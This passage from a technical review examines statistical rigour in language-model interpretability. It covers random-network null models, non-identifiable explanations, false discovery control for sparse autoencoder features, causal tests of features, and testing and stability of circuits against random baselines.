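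In the third task, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

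This last result shows how much the conclusion depends on what the null model holds fixed. The test measures what the later layers add, and it suggests that most of the map of the world is already in the embeddings, although such probes are commonly taken to show that the network builds the map as it processes a name. The embeddings were also learned, so the test does not show that training contributed little to the map.

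### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing from a family of null models and reporting the choice. Each one answers a different question:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | The architecture and the input data | Does the finding require any training? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the embeddings contain | Do the later layers add anything? |
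| One block of layers reinitialised | The rest of the trained network | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on particular neurons or axes? |
| Shuffled labels | All the activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Everything learned up to that point | Did the finding appear before or after this stage of training? |

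A null model that is useless for one method can be informative for another. Rotating all the activations has no effect on an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same predictions. Rotation also preserves distances, so K-means would find the same clusters. But it mixes the neurons together, so it is a good test of a claim that individual neurons have special meanings.

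Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels is the least strict test. A randomly initialised BERT would pass it whenever its activations contained enough information about the words, even though the network had learned nothing. Comparing the trained network with a fully reinitialised one would reveal that the probe's success didn't depend on training. Reinitialising one block can help show which part of a trained network is responsible for a finding, which full reinitialisation can't do.

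Compute is rarely a reason to skip these tests. Rotating activations or replacing one block doesn't require retraining the language model. Testing SAEs takes more compute, because a full test requires training a new SAE on every random network.

### Why a random network can score well

A random network is a poor baseline for "no structure" because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Heap and colleagues give an example in which each input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions. The directions are now the columns of WD, and the same entries of z are active. An SAE could find these directions and correctly describe how the input is built. In their simulations, small random networks also seemed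 to make some data sparser, which would make the directions easier for an SAE to find.

Random networks can also be useful. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) reviews earlier work in which a classifier using the outputs of a random one-layer image network performed about as well as a fully trained network. In their own experiments, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of transformers with random layers, and these models learned some algorithmic tasks.

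If features from trained and random networks get the same score, the likeliest explanation is often that the score cannot detect what training added. Other measures do detect it. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares image networks by how far they agree on which inputs are close neighbours. The average overlap was 0.83 between untrained networks of the same type, about 0.54 between untrained networks of different types, and only 0.19 between trained and untrained networks, so training had thoroughly rearranged the activations. The high overlap among untrained networks also suggests that random networks of one type may give nearly identical results, which would explain why a small improvement can be many standard deviations from the null mean.

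For SAEs on an image model, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Three metrics from earlier work failed to separate them clearly. Those that succeeded included new metrics that match features to labelled concepts in the pictures. Passing this check shows that a metric responds to training. A good metric must do so, but this does not guarantee that the matched features are the ones the model uses.

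The choice of task also matters. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. No single token in the record of a game represents a knight attacking two pieces at once, so a random network has no simple way to pass this information on. A word's part of speech, by contrast, is much easier to read from the input.

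The lobes that Li and colleagues found in Gemma would probably also appear in a randomised network. Code and prose contain different tokens, so features that each respond to one token would still fire together by document type. Finding the same lobes in a randomised network would show that they do not depend on training. They could still reflect real groups in the text, which the network preserves without having learned them.

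Any effect of training can make a network differ from a randomised one, so such a difference does not show that a finding is meaningful. In Filan and colleagues' experiments, networks that had memorised random labels for pictures of noise also had significant clusters.

### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null models leave a deeper problem unsolved. Several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, and all of them may outperform the null model. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data would determine a single answer.

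The paper defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation should answer (μ), the explanations allowed (E), and the measure of error (D). The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q).

The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

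A small example shows how this can fail. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests which parts are responsible by setting the others to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. It does if the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both. All three explanations have zero error, so they would get the same p-value against any set of random networks.

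Further tests are needed to settle the matter, because A alone and B alone are equally simple explanations. If the researcher forces A to be 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever X is. If only B mattered, the output would still follow X, so it would be 0 when X is 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both parts.

In this example, the researcher knows which parts to change. Large networks may contain backup routes that work only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an open problem. If at least one explanation is exactly right, asking more questions can rule out rival explanations but never add any, so limiting the set of questions cannot make the answer more certain.

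The paper distinguishes this redundancy from a second source of non-identifiability, which affects methods such as probes and SAEs that look for patterns without changing the network. If every text about dogs in a dataset also mentions barking, a "dog" feature and a "barking" feature fit the data equally well. The remedy is to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. The SAEs that rebuilt two-thirds of the artificial data from mostly wrong directions show how serious this problem can be when the true features are unknown.

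Clusters have the same problem. For example, the ring of 200 nodes described earlier can be divided in many equally good ways. The paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations. For the ring, this would show that the position of the cuts is arbitrary.

It is less certain how often this happens in large trained networks. The example proves that it can happen, and the paper cites studies of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. But the paper does not measure how much the best explanations of a large model typically differ. If they differ only in a few unimportant parts, the ambiguity may not matter for most purposes.

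### Replies to the objection

One objection is that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. According to the paper, many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. Recognising them as statistical remedies would make it easier to apply them consistently.

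Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. The paper does not deny this, but a realist still needs evidence that favours one algorithm over its rivals. Others would choose between rivals using criteria such as simplicity. Such criteria often help, but they could not be used to choose between A and B, and the paper cites work in which many incompatible circuits remained after selecting for both fit and small size.

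Explanations can also be viewed as summary statistics of what a network does, with no causal claims. According to the paper, this view is acceptable for questions about patterns in the activations. A claim that a component performs a step of a computation needs more, because it implies that changing the component would change the result.

The most practical reply is to judge explanations by whether they are useful. The paper shares this aim but points out that a test of usefulness also needs a null model. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, did not compare their predictions about training against random groups of features. The paper does not require a null model for exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, so a researcher can use clusters to decide what to study next without first showing that they are real.

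## Controlling false discoveries among thousands of features

A researcher looking for hypotheses with a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features to choose from, and some will seem related to any given concept by chance. Suppose we want to know which of 16,000 features respond to positive film reviews. We test each feature for a difference between positive and negative reviews and keep those with a p-value below 0.05. Even if no feature is related to sentiment, about 800 will pass, because 5 per cent of 16,000 is 800.

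The list can be mostly false positives even when some features have real effects. If 100 features are truly related to the reviews and the test detects 80 of them, the other 15,900 add about 795 false positives, which make up about 91 per cent of the list.

### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 16,000 features, 0.05 becomes about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real effects. Both methods require very small p-values, and a permutation test needs at least 319,999 shuffles to produce one this small.

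When there are many tests, researchers often accept some false positives in exchange for finding more real effects. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes this as limiting the percentage of false discoveries instead of trying to avoid any. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

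k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m,

where q is the target rate and m is the number of tests. The researcher then keeps the first k features. Suppose that q is 0.05, m is 16,000 and the rule stops at k = 400, where the p-value is 0.00125. If no feature were related to the concept, about 20 of the 16,000 would have p-values this small. So roughly 20 of the 400 findings, or 5 per cent, are false.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. SAE features often fire together, as the lobes in Gemma showed, so their tests are not independent. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, is valid under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 10 for 16,000 features. *Modifying the false discovery rate procedure based on the information theory* found in simulations that low to medium correlation between features made Benjamini-Hochberg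 allow too many false discoveries, while Benjamini-Yekutieli was too conservative.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over many datasets. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* examines simulated data and real DNA measurements in which no feature had a real effect. When features were correlated, none passed the correction in more than 95 per cent of datasets. In the rest, sometimes as many as 20 per cent of all features passed, which would be 3,200 features in our example. If 1,000 features respond to nearly the same thing, a coincidence that lets one of them pass will probably let most of them pass, so a long list of significant features is weaker evidence than it looks. Shuffling the labels among the texts and repeating the whole analysis shows how often such lists appear by chance, because shuffling keeps the correlations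 between features.

### Synthetic copies of features

These corrections do not rule out associations that arise only because features are correlated. A feature for the word "wonderful" may be associated with positive reviews only because it fires together with a broader feature for praise. Model-X knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the target beyond what all the other features provide. They control the false discovery rate without p-values or assumptions about how the tests depend on each other (*Semi-knockoffs*, 2026).

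Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE features. The method has four steps:

1. Generate a synthetic copy of each feature, its knockoff, without looking at the target. The originals and copies must be exchangeable, which means that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Train one classifier to predict the target from the originals and the copies together.
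3. Give each feature the score W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃ is its weight on the copy.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

   (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

   and keep the features with W ≥ t.

A copy carries no information about the target beyond what the real features contain, so an irrelevant feature is equally likely to score above or below its copy. The number of features that score far below their copies therefore estimates how many irrelevant features score far above theirs.

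Enkhbayar used a 32,768-feature SAE from layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. The procedure selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. He chose the 512 features without using the labels, which avoided double dipping, but this left out 98 per cent of the dictionary, including most of the rare features.

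Enkhbayar concluded that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and three quarters do not, but the second claim does not follow. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak, or because another feature carries the same information, in which case neither adds anything to the other.

The reported gap of 1.79 standard deviations between selected and rejected features is also poor evidence, because it was measured on the same scores used to select the features, which is double dipping. By the same formula, the top quarter of a set of random normal numbers would differ from the rest by about 2.7 standard deviations.

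### Whether a Gaussian copy resembles an SAE feature

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which Enkhbayar's copies probably lack. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution fitted to the covariance of the 512 features. But SAE activations are never negative and are mostly exactly zero. For example, two of the ten highest-scoring features were active on only 5.2 and 6.5 per cent of the inputs. A Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell apart from the real feature.

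*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures failures of exchangeability by the ratio of the likelihood of an original value a and a copy value b to the likelihood of the same values swapped. For exchangeable pairs, the ratio is 1. If the original is 0 and the copy is 0.3, the swapped pair has a copy of exactly 0, which a Gaussian copy produces with probability zero, so the ratio is infinite.

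Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When knockoffs fail*, found that such failures can matter in practice. They used brain scans to create 42 artificial problems with known relevant variables. With Gaussian knockoffs, all five selection methods they tested made too many false discoveries, and a classifier could distinguish the copies from the real data with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers then built each copy by predicting the variable from all the others and adding a prediction error taken from another sample. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51 per cent, about the level of guessing, and error control was restored.

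This remedy might not suit SAE features, which are usually zero, because a prediction plus a borrowed error would rarely equal zero. A better copy would probably need two steps, one to decide whether the feature fires and another to decide how strongly.

Even if exchangeability fails, the share of false features among Enkhbayar's 129 may still be no more than 10 per cent, because the classifier's weights may depend mainly on averages and covariances, which the copies roughly match. One could check this directly by generating artificial labels from a few known features among the 512, running the full procedure and counting how many of the selected features were not used to generate the labels.

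Knockoffs can also miss real effects. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, reports that Gaussian knockoffs found none of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, while a test based on interventions found six. This may be because the numerator in the threshold formula is at least 1, so with q = 0.05 the method selects either no features or at least 20. If only six were relevant, it would select none even with perfect knockoffs.

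### Significant features that do not change the output

Enkhbayar acknowledges that his method finds associations and does not show that a feature causes anything. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) illustrate the difference in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and looked for features that were more active, or less active, when the model failed.

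Of 24,576 features, 146 were still significantly associated with the model's failures after a Holm correction. The feature with the strongest association usually responds to text about cryptographic keys, and here it fired on the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. If the feature caused the failures, removing its contribution from the activations should have reduced them, but the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two.

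The correction worked as intended, because the association was far too strong to be due to chance. But most of the 146 features seem to reflect the single word "keys", since only five passed when the researchers left out the sentences about keys. The "keys" feature also ranked first in only one of five runs with different random seeds, although the model had trouble with the word in all five.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why better statistics on ordinary text cannot solve this problem. In one example, two parts of a network always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first part predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. More text would not reveal this, because the two parts never differ.

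They compared, in four language models, two ways of predicting what happens when a feature is removed. One was a probe, here a regression of the output on the feature's activation. The other was the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activations and takes one backward pass per text. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below 50 per cent partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last position in the text, where many of the features never fired.

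Using gradients to decide which features to test by intervention therefore takes little compute. Gradients are less reliable for predicting the effects of large changes. When the researchers pushed features to five times their maximum activation, most of the actual effects differed from the predicted effects by more than half the predicted size.

Khera combines interventions with control of the false discovery rate. Repeatedly removing a feature gives an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect, so a large value is evidence of an effect. With 89 candidates and a target rate of 0.05, keeping six features requires each to have an e-value of at least 297. This rule is valid however the features depend on each other and whenever the researcher stops collecting data. Five of the six features Khera found had published descriptions that fitted the task. *Certified Interventional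 Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers confidence intervals for intervention experiments that also stay valid when researchers monitor results as they come in.

### Null features and matched controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies a statistical test and a causal test to the same features. The statistical test is enrichment:

enrichment = P(token | feature fires) / P(token),

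where the token is the next one in the text. A feature's concept is the token with the highest enrichment, and the feature passes if the value exceeds 4. The researchers trained four SAEs, on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and tested four null features for each SAE:

- a random direction
- the direction of the most enriched feature with its coordinates shuffled
- the same direction, unshuffled, with random noise added
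- a real feature that almost never fires

All 16 failed the test, with enrichment of at most 1.2. The real features that the second and third kinds were based on scored between 137 and 187.

By the paper's own account, these null features test little, which may be because some of them fire too often to show high enrichment. A feature's enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the share of positions where it fires, so if it fires at half of all positions, no token can be more than twice as common there as in the whole text. The first three kinds of null feature counted as active wherever the activations pointed even slightly in their direction. For a random direction, this might be about half the text, in which case its enrichment could not have reached 4.

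A stricter test would use a null feature that fires at random positions, but as rarely as a real one. Suppose it fires at 100 of 30,000 positions, and one of them happens to come before a token that occurs 60 times in the text. The enrichment is then (1/100)/(60/30,000) = 5, which passes the threshold of 4. With many such tokens to choose from, a coincidence like this is likely. A threshold of 4 can therefore be too low for rare features, although such coincidences could not explain most of the features that the researchers later studied, whose median enrichment was about 55.

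For the causal test, the researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, 600 in all. They chose each feature's concept on one set of texts and measured its effect on another. For 191 features, the concept was too rare in the second set to test, and four others had no suitable control, which left 405. The researchers subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations and computed

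S = (ΔL_concept − ΔL_other) / standard error,

where ΔL is the increase in the model's prediction error, either where the concept comes next or everywhere else. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and the error on the concept increased.

Removing any active feature might disturb the model, so the researchers matched each selected feature with three control features from the same SAE. The controls had similar firing rates and activation strengths but represented different concepts. The researchers removed each control and measured the effect on the selected feature's concept.

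The test supported 183 of the 405 selected features, or 45 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent of controls. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 29 to 58 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours the selected features, because the control result used a majority rule over three controls while each selected feature was judged alone. With one control per feature, the control rate was 2 per cent, close to the 2.5 per cent expected by chance at this threshold. Strong enrichment is therefore some evidence of a feature's causal role, but more than half of the strongly enriched features failed the test.

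The controls match how often and how strongly the selected feature fires, but not where it fires. A feature chosen for its enrichment fires mainly before its concept, while its controls fire mostly elsewhere, so removing a control changes little before the concept. A stricter comparison would subtract a random vector of the same length at the same positions as the selected feature. If subtracting the random vector did as much damage, the effect would come from disturbing the model at those positions rather than from the feature's direction.

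### What a failed causal test means

A feature can also fail a causal test because the test is not sensitive enough. To check for this, the researchers removed directions that, based on gradients, should affect the concept. On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90 per cent of them. On layer 8 of Pythia-410M, removing these directions usually harmed other predictions more than the concept, so the check could not show whether the test worked there. On Pythia-160M alone, 40 per cent of enriched features passed the test.

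The results also depend on the intervention. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65 per cent of them, though this test had no matched controls. At least one of the two interventions, removal or activation, supported 70 per cent. A feature that fails the removal test may have a backup, or its effect may be too small to detect. It is still a good indicator of when the concept is present, but that test provides no evidence that the model uses it to predict the concept.

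Researchers often describe a feature as "the feature for" a concept, which can mean any of these claims:

| Claim | Suitable test | Rival explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is associated with the concept | Enrichment or knockoffs, with control of false discoveries | Chance, or something else that occurs with the concept |
| The feature matters to behaviour | Removing or activating it and measuring the output | Damage that any change of the same size would cause |
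| The feature matters specifically to the concept | Comparing the effect on the concept with effects on other things | The feature simply fires more often near the concept |

Whether a feature matters also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos, tiny particles from space, from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. Features for the brightness and quality of the signal passed tests on new data with matched controls, but removing them barely changed the predicted direction. The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error in direction, and this output did depend on features for brightness and quality.

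### Trying many clusterings

Clusters raise the same problem when a researcher tries several analyses and reports the best one. Suppose we test a network for communities with every number of clusters from 2 to 21, each at a threshold of 0.05. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64 per cent. Tests on the same network are correlated, so the chance is probably lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent. The same problem arises when a researcher tries several resolution settings, which make an algorithm such as Leiden favour larger or smaller communities, or several measures of similarity, as Li and colleagues did with five measures of co-firing.

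The remedy is to repeat the whole search on the null data:

1. For each number of clusters, compute the real network's z-score against the null networks, and record the highest.
2. Do the same for every null network, trying all the same numbers of clusters.
3. Compare the real network's highest z-score with the highest z-scores of the null networks.

The z-scores are needed because raw scores such as the n-cut rise with the number of clusters. If the null distribution is normal, a z-score of 2.5 from a single try has a p-value of about 0.006. But if 2.5 is the highest z-score from 20 independent tries, about 12 per cent of null networks would have a highest z-score at least that large. Comparing the highest z-score with the highest from each null network also accounts for correlation between the tries, because the null networks go through the same tests.

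Tests of individual clusters also need a correction for multiple comparisons. If we tested each of the 814 clusters that Bhalla and colleagues found for a link to some topic, and none had one, about 41 would still pass at the 0.05 level by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the share of false findings, but clusters from different resolutions often contain many of the same items, so their tests are strongly dependent.

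None of these corrections works if the researcher leaves out some of the attempts. Filan and colleagues reported that their test failed with two clusters, which showed readers that the result depended on the number of clusters. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a main comparison that was written down before it was run, with a promise to withdraw the claim if the confidence interval included zero. It also lists the changes made after the first result was seen, which were to the definition of a concept, the method of removal and the number of controls. The first version supported 46 per cent of selected features and 7 per cent of controls. The revisions barely changed the rate for selected features but considerably lowered the rate for controls.

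## Circuits compared with random circuits

A search for a circuit has far more candidates than a search over numbers of clusters, because a circuit could be any few dozen of the thousands of connections in a language model. Researchers therefore need to know how well a randomly chosen circuit would do on the same task.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

The components of a circuit are usually a transformer's feedforward layers and its attention heads, which copy information from one word to another. An edge joins two components when the later one takes the earlier one's output as input. To find the edges that matter for a task, researchers run the model on prompts for that task, change what each edge carries, and keep the edges that affect the answer most. Many methods estimate these effects from gradients, because testing thousands of edges one by one is slow.

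To score a circuit, researchers disable, or ablate, the rest of the network and measure how well the network still performs. Zero ablation sets the disabled edges to zero, while patching gives them the values they would have on a similar prompt without the key information. For the prompt "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the altered prompt has different names, so the disabled edges carry no information about who received the apple.

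Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 3 units higher than "John" on the original prompt and scores the two names equally on the altered one. If the circuit alone scores "Mary" 2.4 units higher, it recovers 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. This percentage is a common measure of faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the model. Whether 80 per cent is a good result depends on how other circuits score.

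### Five tests for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into five formal tests. Three test whether a circuit meets an ideal standard, which requires that it performs as well as the model (mechanism preservation), that the model cannot do the task without it (mechanism localisation), and that it has no unnecessary edges (minimality). The other two, sufficiency and partial necessity, are more flexible and compare the circuit with random circuits.

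| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (preservation) | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of inputs | How far the observed share is from one half | Binomial, with a success probability of 0.6 |
| Independence (localisation) | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | A measure of dependence called HSIC, which also detects curved relationships | The same scores shuffled among inputs |
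| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing over 90 per cent of irrelevant edges | Share of irrelevant edges that matter less | Binomial, with a success probability of 0.9 |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90 per cent of random circuits | Share of random circuits beaten | Binomial, with a success probability of 0.9 |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at most 90 per cent of random circuits | Share of random circuits that do less damage | Binomial, with a success probability of 0.9 |

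The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which ones those are. Shi and colleagues created examples by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, and applied a Bonferroni correction because they tested every edge.

In the three idealised tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it. A bad circuit is therefore more likely to pass when it is tested on few prompts. For example, if a circuit outscores the model on only 2 of 10 prompts, the equivalence test gives a p-value of 0.18 and the circuit passes. The test also ignores the size of each difference. Given enough prompts, it would fail a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt, but it would pass one that scored far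 above the model on half of them and far below it on the rest.

The sufficiency test works the other way round, so passing it requires positive evidence. Suppose a researcher draws 100 random circuits and the candidate beats 96 of them. If its true success rate were 90 per cent, the probability of at least 96 wins would be

p = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.024,

where the sum runs from k = 96 to 100. The researcher therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. With 95 wins, p is about 0.058 and the circuit fails. A circuit that truly beats 95 per cent of random circuits would reach 96 wins only about 44 per cent of the time.

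A candidate that wins all 100 comparisons has a p-value of about 0.00003. This is strong evidence that the candidate belongs in the top 10 per cent of circuits, but it does not mean that only 3 in 100,000 random circuits would do as well. For the simpler null hypothesis that the candidate is itself a random draw, the permutation formula gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

### Results for six circuits

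Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two synthetic circuits and four that other researchers had discovered. The synthetic circuits came from Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x.

The discovered circuits perform these tasks:

- **Induction:** continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley" has appeared earlier.
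- **Indirect object:** name the person who receives something, as in the example with Mary and John.
- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- **Docstring:** predict the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the other two are in much smaller transformers.

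| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit wins) | Independence | Minimality | Size of random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | Necessity against random circuits from the rest of the model | Necessity against random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
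| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass | 30% | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail | 90% | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail | 90% | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Disputed | 30% | Pass | Fail |

The paper reports conflicting results on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Its main table lists the circuit as passing the minimality test, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter significantly more than irrelevant ones.

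The larger circuits that failed contain edges that perform the task, but also many that do not. Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or about 20 per cent of those in the indirect-object circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weak evidence of independence. Its dataset has only 40 passages of text, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their idealised tests miss a real defect. The measured dependence was 0.001 for the induction, indirect-object and docstring circuits, but the p-values were 0.669, 0.01 and 0.01 respectively. Values from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the verdicts may differ partly because the amount of data differs.

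### Which random circuits to draw

Arbitrary sets of edges are the easiest random circuits to beat. Suppose a task needs a chain of three edges, and each random circuit keeps 2 per cent of the model's edges. Only about 8 in every million of these circuits keep the whole chain. In the rest, the answer depends on the values the researcher put into the disabled edges. Any candidate circuit that keeps the chain will beat them, even if most of its other edges are useless.

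*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces circuits for the concept of animacy, or being alive, in four language models. When the discovered circuits first reached 85 per cent faithfulness, they scored between 85.6 and 93.5 percentage points higher than random edge sets of the same size, which restored almost none of the performance.

The same paper includes a more demanding check, which removes a circuit's strongest edges and searches again. In GPT-2, removing 20 of these edges left no circuit with a faithfulness above 2.4 per cent. This is good evidence against a completely separate backup circuit. The check cannot rule out alternative circuits that partly overlap with the original, because removing even one essential edge they shared would eliminate them too.

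Shi and colleagues built each random circuit from random walks from the input to the output, adding walks until the circuit reached the chosen size. This avoids broken paths, so every random circuit can pass some information to the output. Beating these circuits is therefore stronger evidence than beating random circuits with broken paths.

Larger random circuits are harder to outperform because they may contain the whole candidate. If a random circuit kept each edge with probability 0.9, it would contain a given 20-edge circuit about 12 per cent of the time, but a given 50-edge circuit only 0.5 per cent of the time. As random circuits grow, small candidates therefore stop outperforming them sooner, so the figures of 30 and 90 per cent in the table do not show that the indirect-object circuit is better than the induction circuit. Shi and colleagues recommend comparing a candidate's success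 rate with the probability that a random circuit contains it. On that comparison, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

Random circuits can also match the candidate's number of edges in each layer. Edges in the last layers act directly on the output, so a candidate concentrated there might beat random circuits spread across the model for that reason alone. A stricter version keeps part of the candidate and draws the rest at random, which tests whether the remaining edges contribute anything. The greater-than circuit would probably fail this test if the researcher chose carefully which half to keep.

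The results also depend on the type of ablation. With patching, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This may be because a fully patched model has no preference between the two answers, while a partly patched one can prefer the wrong answer. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

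The candidate circuit usually has an advantage over these random circuits because it was found by a search and they were not. As with modularity, a fair comparison would run the same search on null data, such as a model with randomised weights, and score the best circuit it finds. Scoring the candidate on new prompts would remove another part of its advantage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of the comparisons it recommends, but those tests keep the trained weights and randomise only the choice of edges.

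### How much circuits vary

A circuit can beat every random circuit and still depend heavily on the prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence with bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size. They made 100 such datasets and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them.

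The table gives the average overlap. Subject-verb agreement is the task of choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |

These overlaps are far above chance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this analysis, so only about 1 in 80 pairs of random 20-edge circuits would share an edge. But a researcher who reports "the circuit" for a task implies that another sample of prompts would give nearly the same one, which requires much more overlap than exceeding chance does. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight results in the table qualifies.

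Some of the instability comes from circuits that hardly worked. On the indirect-object task, the resampled Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts. In a related experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits for this task had only 3 to 12 edges. If two six-edge circuits differ in one edge, their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, so only identical six-edge circuits would pass the threshold of 0.8. However, GPT-2's circuits for the same task disagreed with the model on only 11 per cent of prompts, and their average overlap was still only 0.67.

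The settings of the search can matter even more than the prompts. The researchers tried seven combinations of settings for the greater-than task on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the circuits had almost the same error, 19 or 20 per cent, but one circuit had 10 edges and shared only three of them with the most typical circuit, which had 28 edges. When the researchers varied several settings at once on GPT-2 small, they found 330 circuits, which together used 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Only four edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits.

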